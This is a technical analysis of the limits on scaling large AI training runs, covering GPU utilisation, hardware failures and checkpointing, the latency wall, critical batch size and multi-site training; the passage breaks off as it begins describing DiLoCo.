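In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of scaling on Nvidia H100 GPUs, with eight GPUs per server. For weak scaling, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the weights. Each GPU processed two 4,096-token texts per step.

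Beyond 128 GPUs, some communication was always exposed. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, while power per GPU fell by only about 6%, from 658 to 620 W. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore gave about 10 times the throughput (16 × 0.63). Energy per token, which is power divided by throughput, rose by a factor of about 1.5 (0.94 ÷ 0.63).

The loss comes from the way the GPUs collect the weights. They form a ring and pass pieces from neighbour to neighbour, which takes 127 steps with 128 GPUs and 2,047 steps with 2,048. The pieces get smaller as the ring grows, but each step has a fixed delay. If that delay is 5 microseconds, it adds up to 0.6 milliseconds per layer in the small ring and 10 milliseconds in the large one. At 40% utilisation, the forward pass through one of the model's 32 layers takes about 9 milliseconds, which is long enough to cover the delay in the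 small ring but not in the large one.

To test strong scaling, Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 texts and increased the number of servers from 2 to 32. Utilisation fell from 40% to under 15%, even though they chose the best division of work at each size, so 16 times as many GPUs trained less than six times as fast. With 32 servers, eight GPUs shared each text.

Most of the weak-scaling loss can be avoided with tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs and so shortens the rings that collect weights. When Fernandez and colleagues added it at 2,048 GPUs, throughput rose by 52.6% and each GPU drew only 30 W more. Throughput per GPU was then about 96% of its level at 128 GPUs, and energy per token was only about 3% higher. The evidence for diminishing returns in a well-tuned run therefore comes mainly from strong scaling, where utilisation also fell by more than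 30% between 512 and 2,048 GPUs for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters.

The study also did not test hybrid sharding, which confines the collection of weights to smaller groups of GPUs. Its fast links connected eight GPUs, compared with 72 in newer racks. Most tests used the 7-billion-parameter model, and larger models would not necessarily do better, since exposed communication grew with model size in these tests.

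Meta lost much less throughput per GPU when it trained a far larger model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that going from about 8,000 to 16,000 H100s, with the same number of tokens per batch, reduced utilisation from 43% to 41%, so twice as many GPUs were 1.9 times as fast. In the strong-scaling test of Fernandez and colleagues, each doubling reduced throughput per GPU by more than a fifth. The Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, and for most of the run the batch was 16 million tokens. Each of its 16,384 GPUs therefore had over 100 times as much arithmetic per step as a GPU in the 32-server test, which leaves far more time for communication to take place during the arithmetic.

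### What developers report for large runs

The table converts published figures to shares of the chip's 16-bit peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the figure for the first LLaMA, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the one for MegaScale, a ByteDance training system. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a language model.

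| Run | Chips | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | 2,048 A100s | 154 | 49% |
| MegaScale, 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | n/a | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 405 | 41% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | H100s, number n/a | 390 | 39% |
| Meta's test, 2026 | 98,304 H100s | 450 | 46% |
| Beam, 2026 | B300s, number n/a | 473 | 21% |

Utilisation does not clearly fall as chips are added. Meta's test used six times as many GPUs as Llama 3 and ran faster on each one, at 450 TFLOP/s. But Salpekar and colleagues don't state the precision, and if the test used 8-bit arithmetic, that speed would be only 23% of the GPU's 8-bit peak.

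The type of chip seems to matter more. Fernandez and colleagues found that utilisation fell from 60% on A100s to 41% on H100s for the same training task, because arithmetic was more than three times as fast on the H100s but the fast links between chips were only 50% faster. The H100s still trained 2.2 times as fast. Beam's B300s have more than twice the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, but did barely more useful work per second than the H100s in Meta's test.

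That comparison is not entirely fair, because Meta's test used a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights, while the Beam report counts only the parameters each token activates. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* explains why mixture-of-experts models have lower utilisation. They can need more memory traffic for the same arithmetic, and the gradients that chips exchange can cover all the experts, including those a given token skips. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites a mixture-of-experts run in which communication took 32% of training time and utilisation dropped to 27.9%.

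Such a model can still be cheaper to train. If it needs a third as much arithmetic to reach the same quality and runs at half the useful speed, it takes a third fewer GPU-hours.

Utilisation also depends on the stage of training. Beam's fell to 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of 512,000. Part of that drop occurs because the developers don't count the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones, which is about 2% of the total in the main stage but a much larger share with long texts.

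xAI had a utilisation of around 11% across some 500,000 GPUs, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to exceed 40%. The 11% is weak evidence about the cost of scale. It covers a whole fleet, and GPUs can sit partly idle between experiments while researchers study the results.

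### How often a large run fails

Utilisation usually measures speed while a run is working. Developers also lose time when the run stops. They use the term "effective training time" for the share of elapsed time that advances the training.

In a conventional run, one broken GPU can stop all the others. If each chip causes a failure once every M hours on average, and failures are independent, then N chips cause one every M ÷ N hours on average.

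During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and 47 planned ones. That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours, which is almost six years for a single GPU. At the same rate, a run on one million GPUs would be interrupted unexpectedly about every three minutes.

Meta's breakdown of what caused the interruptions contains an error. The listed counts add up to 419, but the 148 cases of faulty GPUs are 35% of that total, not the printed 30.1%. By these counts, GPUs and their memory caused 64% of the interruptions, rather than the 58.7% Meta gives.

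Other clusters have had quite different failure rates:

| Source of the rate | GPU-hours per failure | Interval at one million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, jobs with 1,024 GPUs | 8,000 | 30 seconds |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 51,000 | 3 minutes |
| Meta, later run with 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 5 minutes |
| Typical range for commodity GPUs | 80,000–100,000 | 5–6 minutes |

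The first row comes from *TrainMover* (2024) and the last from *FFTrainer* (2025). The other two new figures are from Salpekar and colleagues, who report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in the later run. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 40% fewer per GPU than for Llama 3. They estimate one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but at the later run's rate the interval would be 50 minutes.

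Failures per chip may not keep declining. Memory was the most common cause of failure in Meta's later run, and newer packages contain more of it. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, which had less than half as much memory.

### How often to save

To avoid starting over, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other values needed to continue training. After a failure, they load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

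Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Suppose each save stops training for a time C, the run saves once every T, and failures come M apart on average. Saving takes a share C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work, a share T/(2M) of the time. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

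T = √(2CM)

The share of time lost is then √(2C/M). The table applies this formula to the Llama 3 failure rate, with a 10-second stop for each save. The last column also includes a three-minute restart after every failure.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best time between saves | Lost to saving and repeating | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 8 minutes | 4% | 2% |
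| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 33% | 99% |

These approximations become rough in the last row, but a million chips that all stop for three minutes at every failure would still make almost no progress. Saving faster helps with only part of the problem. *FFTrainer* names two obstacles to saving more often, the size of the checkpoints and the storage network, which is often slower than the training network.

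Restarts also take longer in larger runs. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. With 98,000 GPUs, a restart took up to 10 minutes in total. A 10-minute restart leaves 44% of the time for training when failures come every 18 minutes, and would leave 80% if they came every 50 minutes, before counting repeated work.

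Developers have become much better at handling failures in clusters of a given size. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta's OPT training run on 992 A100s took about 57 days instead of the 25 its speed implied. Failures and their consequences therefore took up 56% of the time. Llama 3 had more than 90% effective training time on 16 times as many GPUs, and Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs had 95–97%.

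*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97% effective training time in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance's system also found 38,236 open failures and 5,948 hidden ones in three months. These can't all have come from that one job, although *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes them to it. The job would have failed every three minutes and, at 97% effective time, had about five seconds to recover from each failure.

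### Slow chips and wrong results

A slow chip, like a broken one, can hold up a run because the other chips have to wait for it. If each chip has a one in 100,000 chance of a delay in any step, a run with 16,384 chips has a delay in 15% of its steps, and a run with 100,000 chips has one in 63%.

Overheating, network faults and other programs running on the same server can slow training. *TrainMover* cites a study in which competing programs and network anomalies slowed it by 35% on average. Llama 3's training throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because GPUs lower their clock speeds when the weather gets hot.

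Finding the slow chip is difficult because all the others appear slow too. Meta's tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time in each exchange, because the others are already waiting when a late GPU joins. A related tool looks for the GPU responsible when a run hangs. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, this tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

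Silent errors are worse, because the chip returns a wrong result and keeps running. The all-reduce can then spread the error to every copy of the model. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent errors. Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

In Meta's later run, 37 of 678 interruptions came from silent errors or invalid numbers. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Meta now tests suspect servers by having them repeat the same training steps and comparing the results. This finds faulty hardware, but it takes servers out of use and can miss a chip that makes mistakes only occasionally.

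### Recovering without stopping everything

Newer methods are designed to keep most of a training run going when one part fails. Meta's method divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. If a GPU breaks, only its group drops out. The others continue with a slightly smaller batch, and the repaired group copies their current state when it rejoins. In its first step back, it contributes a gradient of zero so that all groups end up with the same weights.

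Salpekar and colleagues tried this on 98,304 GPUs and calculated that it would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. (The printed formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but the result is right.) The 80% assumes each failure stops the whole run for about three minutes. In the test, removing the failed group took three minutes and adding it back took about another 100 seconds, which lowers the figure to 72%. A software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use caused half of the three-minute delay. Meta had since found solutions to both but had not yet repeated the test at full size.

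Multiplying speed by effective time gives a rough estimate of the total loss. Llama 3 ran at 405 TFLOP/s per GPU for at least 90% of the time, an average of about 365. Meta's larger test reached 450 TFLOP/s per GPU, which averages 360 at 80% effective time and about 320 at 72%. On these figures, each GPU did between 1% and 12% less useful work when there were six times as many. The models were different and the larger test was short, so this does not measure the effect of scale alone, but the loss is much smaller than the 37% that Fernandez and colleagues found.

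When a group of chips drops out, the model trains on less data for a while, which might harm it. Meta tested this with small models on 256 GPUs and found no lasting difference in quality, even when it removed three groups at once.

Kim and colleagues speed up recovery from failures that leave the hardware usable, such as a brief network fault. These made up 23% of failures in a set of large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU cluster. Their system keeps the model in memory when the training program crashes and has a second copy of the program ready to take over, though broken hardware still requires a conventional restart. On up to 72 A100s, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best existing methods. In a simulation with 131,072 GPUs, effective training time stayed above 95% even with such a failure every 10 minutes.

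Google DeepMind has simulated even larger systems. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train separately and combine their weights in the background, so none has to wait for a failed group. The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, almost six times the Llama 3 rate, so its 150,000 chips fail about as often as 870,000 would at that rate. If every failure stops the whole system, 72% of its capacity does useful work. Continuing with the remaining chips raises this to 88%, and dividing the chips into eight groups that train separately raises it to 98%.

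Eight groups still achieve 80% with 2.4 million simulated chips, or about 14 million at the Llama 3 rate. These results assume that the system can rearrange itself within tens of seconds after a failure. Meta needed about three minutes with 98,304 GPUs, and no test at that size achieved the assumed speed.

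## Is there a largest training run that can finish in time?

A developer needs more chips to finish a larger run in the same time, but past some size, adding chips stops helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated the limits for a three-month run. With H100s and 2024 methods, utilisation starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Better links between servers could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Above about 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months, a limit they call the latency wall.

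*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, gives 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ instead. The paper's calculations give the same numbers, which its abstract rounds to powers of ten. The rounding matters little because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their estimates to be off by as much as one or two orders of magnitude.

### A simplified model of training

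Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a model as a stack of blocks, each with two matrix multiplications, because these operations make up most of the arithmetic. They leave out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. In their mixture-of-experts version, each token uses one expert per block and every expert receives the same number of tokens. They also assume that chips never fail. These simplifications make the results optimistic.

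The volume of data in an all-reduce follows from a short argument. Suppose N chips each hold one part of a sum. At least N − 1 messages have to pass before any chip can know the total, and the other N − 1 chips must then receive it. That makes 2(N − 1) messages, so each chip receives about two numbers for every number in the result. For the 140 GB of gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 280 GB per step, or 2.8 seconds over an 800-gigabit link. (Switches that do the adding themselves can roughly halve this.)

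Each chip exchanges almost the same amount of data whether training uses 100 copies of the model or 100,000. But if the batch size is fixed, each copy has far less arithmetic to overlap with that exchange at 100,000 copies.

Larger models run into this problem because compute grows faster than the work in each step. Under the Chinchilla rule (Hoffmann et al., 2022), training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as many tokens and 100 times as much compute. To finish in the same three months, it needs 100 times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step, and the run takes ten times as many steps.

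### Why utilisation falls first

Smaller pieces of work are harder to do efficiently. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ FLOP but moves only about 3n² numbers, so halving n cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. In 8-bit arithmetic, memory speed limits an H100 unless the matrices are at least 896 numbers wide. Links between servers are slower still, so the piece of work on each server has to be much larger.

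Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among chips. The table gives the largest three-month run, in FLOP, that stays above their threshold of 80% of the utilisation a single GPU can sustain.

| Hardware | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
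| Fast links between all H100s | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links and a tenth of the delay | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the delay | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, faster links alone raise the threshold 20-fold and shorter delays alone raise it fivefold, but the two together raise it 2,500-fold. However, the paper describes the combined case as perhaps unrealistic, and its conclusion puts the possible gain from better interconnects at about 100-fold at most.

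Hardware has already improved on the first row. For a 72-GPU GB300 rack, the paper's bandwidth formula gives a threshold of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This is probably too high, since the fuller simulation gives only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP even with fast links between all H100s. A few times 10²⁹ FLOP is a safer guess for 2026 hardware.

### The latency wall

A developer can make up for low utilisation by buying more chips, but not for delay, because the layers and training steps still have to run in sequence. A simple version of the limit depends only on the run's duration T, the batch size B in tokens, and the minimum time t per step.

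A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so

compute C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

number of steps = 20N/B

The steps take at least t × 20N/B, which must not exceed T. The largest model therefore has N = TB/(20t) parameters, and the largest run is

C = 0.3 × (TB/t)²

A three-month run with a batch of 60 million tokens and 0.05 seconds per step would have time for about 156 million steps. The largest model it could train would have about 470 trillion parameters and require about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

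Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use very different inputs, with a batch of 4 million tokens and a model of 100 blocks. They allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, half for the shortest time they measured on an A100 and half for the network. Each block needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. The formula gives 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The two results are close because only the ratio B/t matters, and the first example has a batch 15 times as large and steps 14 times as long.

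The first example is more realistic, since a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters is unlikely to have as few as 100 blocks. At 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, the paper's rules for how batch size and depth grow imply a batch of about 90 million tokens and between 800 and 1,600 blocks, depending on which of two depth rules is used. A step would then take at least 0.03 to 0.06 seconds. When Epoch AI lets the batch grow by this rule, the limit moves to about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP.

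Present runs are nowhere near such speeds. In Meta's test with 98,304 GPUs, a step took about 20 seconds.

The limit is lower for a run that also keeps its chips busy. Filling every stage of the pipeline makes a step take at least three times as long as sending a single batch through as fast as possible. Because the limit falls with the square of the step time, tripling the step time cuts the limit to a ninth, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

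Because the limit grows with the square of the training time, a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month one. The limit also rises with the square of any reduction in the delay per multiplication. Cutting that delay to 0.9 microseconds, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard as a generous lower bound for anything like present interconnects, would raise the limit 100-fold. But Epoch AI finds that delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

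### Critical batch size

The remaining factor is the batch size. If developers could increase it as much as they liked, there would be no largest training run that could finish in time, because a run could process all its data in a few very large steps.

Each batch gives an estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, so doubling the batch improves it a great deal and the run needs about half as many steps. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more examples improves it little. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two regimes.

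Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off with a formula in 2018. In the form that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, give it, the number of tokens needed to reach a certain quality is

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

where D_min is the number needed with small batches and B_crit is the critical batch size. The number of steps is D/B, which can never fall below D_min/B_crit.

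| Batch size, relative to critical | Tokens, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

Raising the batch size from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by 60% but requires 60% more tokens. Another fourfold increase cuts the steps by less than 40% and multiplies the tokens by 2.5.

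The ceiling formula has to account for this. If B is set to the critical batch size, the formula describes a run that a developer could match only by using unlimited compute on ever larger batches. A run that actually uses the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps, so it can train a model only half as large. That model reaches the quality that a small-batch run would reach with a quarter of the ceiling's compute.

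### How fast does the critical batch size grow?

For their main results, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. They reason that a better model makes smaller errors, so it takes more examples to tell which direction would improve it further. At that rate, a million times as much compute allows a batch only ten times as large.

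Newer experiments suggest that the critical batch size grows faster than earlier work indicated, and for a different reason. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it grows as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens, and hardly depends on model size. Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras obtained an exponent of 0.462 with a different model design, dataset and training schedule. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps to 246 training results. The fitted formula also implies that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and barely on model size.

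The table extends several such rules to 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 trained on, and to 8,000 trillion, the number for a run at the latency wall. Some rules describe the critical batch size. Others describe the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens and is usually smaller than the critical one. The figures for Bergsma and colleagues assume texts of 4,096 tokens.

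| Rule | Type | Grows as | At 15 trillion tokens | At 8,000 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, assumed | critical | D^0.33 | 10 million | 84 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues | optimal | D^0.38 | 14 million | 150 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | critical | D^0.47 | 28 million | 530 million |
| Schaipp | optimal | D^0.57 | 19 million | 670 million |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | optimal | D^0.69 | 100 million | 7.5 billion |

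At present scale, most of the rules give batch sizes within a factor of three of each other, and the 16 million tokens that Meta used for most of the Llama 3 run falls in that range. At the wall, the batch sizes differ by a factor of about 90. According to Epoch AI, utilisation would start to fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Combined with the paper's depth rules, their rule would also move the wall to roughly 10³⁴ FLOP. Under DeepSeek's rule, even efficient runs could reach 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that rather optimistic.

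The baseline in the 2024 paper therefore looks too pessimistic, but nobody has tested these rules near the wall. One of the large runs that Bergsma and colleagues used to check their fits trained on about 100 billion tokens, and a run at the wall would need 80,000 times as many. The fits are also sensitive to small changes in the data. When Schaipp fitted a rule directly to the best batch sizes in one dataset, leaving out the largest token budgets lowered the exponent from 0.584 to 0.468. At 8,000 trillion tokens, that change reduces the predicted best batch size from 910 million tokens to 170 million.

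The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that in the OLMo language models it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, with a similar pattern at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Starting with small batches and enlarging them later let the smaller model train in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result. In the ceiling formula, that reduction would allow a run three times as large.

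### Better optimisers

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The fits by Bergsma and colleagues and by Schaipp come from runs with AdamW, long the standard optimiser. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought optimisers that use more information about the shape of the error might allow much larger batches, but doubted these optimisers would ever be practical for the largest models.

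Evidence for larger batches has since grown. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW scales every weight separately. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. Muon's batch contained at least 25 million tokens, twice as many as AdamW's. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives about 8 million for that much data. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives a theory in which Muon's critical batch size depends on its settings and on how noisy the gradients are.

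*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compared five optimisers on 1.7 billion tokens, tuning each one at every batch size. SOAP did best with smaller batches, but Shampoo, a related method, did best with the largest. An optimiser that looks mediocre in small experiments might therefore be the right one for a very large run.

Batches can exceed the critical size given by the older rules with little effect on loss, a measure of prediction error. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model was trained on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens, and the losses differed by at most 0.004. The rule of Zhang and colleagues puts the critical size for that amount of data at 0.9 million tokens. All of these experiments show that the limit depends on the method, but they are tiny beside a run of 10²⁸ FLOP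 and don't show how far the limit can move.

### Wider, shallower and sparser models

Chips can share the extra work of a wider model, but every added layer makes each step longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph based their depth rule on the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the number of layers grew as N^0.27. This describes what developers did, not what works best. If depth stayed at 100 blocks and the batch grew only at the paper's cautious rate, the ceiling formula would give a limit of about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. It is unclear how much quality such a wide, shallow model would lose. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on the question, and in 2025 Bergsma and colleagues still listed depth as a topic for future work.

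Sparsity has a less obvious effect. If a model trains on k tokens for each parameter that a token uses, the ceiling becomes

C = (6/k) × (TB/t)²

which gives 0.3 for k = 20. For DeepSeek-V3, k was 400. With the same batch and step time, the ceiling for such a model would be 20 times lower, at about 10³⁰ FLOP. More tokens would allow a larger batch, which offsets part of the reduction.

A mixture of experts gets more out of each operation, so a lower ceiling in FLOP does not mean a less capable model. But sparsity would loosen the limit on compute only if the batch size grew faster than the square root of the number of experts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, without direct evidence, that it grows exactly as the square root.

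Developers could also train a larger model on fewer tokens. Halving k doubles the ceiling, but the model performs worse for the compute used, and Epoch AI considers this an implausible solution. Bergsma and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, training smaller models on more tokens. In their tests with large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter on both time and compute. That advice applies when a larger model makes every step slower. When they assumed that chips could do all the work on a token at once, so that training time depended only on the number of steps, large models with little data finished sooner. Conditions near the latency wall are closer to this second case, although the layers would still have to run in order.

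### Reinforcement learning

The limits described so far apply to pre-training, in which the text already exists and the chips can process all the tokens of a batch together. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its attempts one token at a time.

In reinforcement learning, if n attempts run in parallel and each token takes τ seconds, the model generates at most n/τ tokens a second. This rate replaces B/t. At the latency wall, pre-training processes about 1.1 billion tokens a second. At 2.4 milliseconds per token, the limit for Kimi K3 on a GB300 rack, reinforcement learning would need 2.7 million simultaneous attempts to match that rate.

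With 10,000 attempts at a time, the model would generate at most 32 trillion tokens in three months. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating these tokens and learning from them would take 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Buying more chips would raise this total only if the developer also ran more attempts at once.

Long tasks further limit the number of updates a training run can make. At 2.4 milliseconds per token, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes four minutes. If each update waits for new attempts, three months is enough time for about 32,000 updates. An attempt of 10 million tokens takes almost seven hours, which reduces the number to about 320. Running tests or waiting for other software adds to the delay.

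Other features of reinforcement learning help developers. Attempts at different tasks are independent, so they need no communication while they run. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, so the gradient is noisy and using very many attempts per update may still be useful. Developers can also start new attempts before an update has finished, although the model then learns partly from the output of an older version of itself.

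Reinforcement learning on long tasks probably tightens the limit. How much depends on how many attempts can go into each update before adding more stops improving the model, which is the counterpart of the critical batch size. The batch-size studies above measured pre-training and do not provide this number for reinforcement learning.

### How many years of growth remain?

The table shows when training runs would reach each limit if compute grew 5× a year, Epoch AI's current estimate, or 4.2× a year, the rate in the 2024 paper. Both projections start from Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, July 2025).

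| Limit for a three-month run | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | At 5 times a year | At 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation falls, H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ | 40 | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| Utilisation falls, fast links everywhere | 4 × 10²⁹ | 800 | late 2029 | early 2030 |
| Latency wall, baseline | 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000 | early 2032 | late 2032 |
| Latency wall, batch rule of Zhang and colleagues | about 10³⁴ | 20 million | 2036 | 2037 |

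The first date agrees with the "around 3 years" that Epoch AI gave in November 2024, but partly by luck. The largest known run then was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first threshold is 400 times larger, which would take about four years to reach at growth of four or five times a year. The estimates agree because Grok 4 was ahead of that trend. If the speculative LessWrong estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026 is right, the threshold is 15 times larger than that model's run, and reaching it would take a little under two years at the faster rate.

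No single site yet has the hardware for such a run. At 40% utilisation, all of Colossus 2 would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time would need more than six million H100-equivalents, and a run at the baseline wall would need more than six billion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Unless chips become far cheaper, developers will run out of money well before they reach the latency wall.

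## Can one training run span several data centres?

Developers would split a training run mainly because no single site can get enough electricity. If the trend that Pilz and colleagues found continues, the leading system of June 2030 would need 9 GW, while the largest site in November 2026 had about 1 GW for its computing equipment. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between a company that links several of its own large sites and a community that pools its computers without a central owner. The company can lay its own fibre, but the community has to use ordinary internet connections.

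### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, describes how a company could train one model across data centres near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilisation, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

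The sites use data parallelism, so they exchange gradients once per step. Tensor parallelism between sites would be far too slow. An 80-layer model split this way needs some 320 all-reduces per step, and light in fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. Over that distance, the all-reduces would add at least 1.6 seconds to every step.

Whether one exchange per step is affordable depends on how long a step lasts. Epoch AI extrapolates from the work of Bergsma and colleagues to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then has about 1.8 million steps, and to finish in 100 days each can take 4.8 seconds. The exchange has two parts:

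travel time = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 ms

transfer time = 72 trillion gradients × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second = about 190 ms

Including a small allowance for switches, the exchange takes about 220 ms, less than 5% of a step. Even if none of it overlapped with the calculation, the run would take at most five extra days.

Distance alone accounts for only 0.5% of the step. It would matter much more near the latency wall, where a step takes 0.03 to 0.06 seconds and a single trip round the ring would take 40% to 80% of that time. The batch size is a more immediate uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives a critical batch size of about 280 million tokens for this amount of data. Each step would then last 1.2 seconds, and the same exchange would take 18% of that time. Four times the bandwidth would reduce this to about 6%.

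Connecting the data centres at six petabits a second would take 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that it would cost only $410 million. About $290 million of that would pay for laying 120 pairs of fibres, and the rest would buy switches. The total is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the GPU racks would cost another $150 billion.

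The budget leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits a second per channel, the ring needs about 345,000 of them. If each cost $5,000, they would add $1.7 billion, four times the cost of the rest of the network. The network's total cost would still be under 1% of the combined cost of the buildings and racks.

Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first and to split runs only when they have no other way to get the power. Long links add points of failure and make scheduling and checkpointing harder, and every site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a network of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

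### Training apart and averaging the results

Sites with slower links can exchange data less often. The best-known way to do this is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
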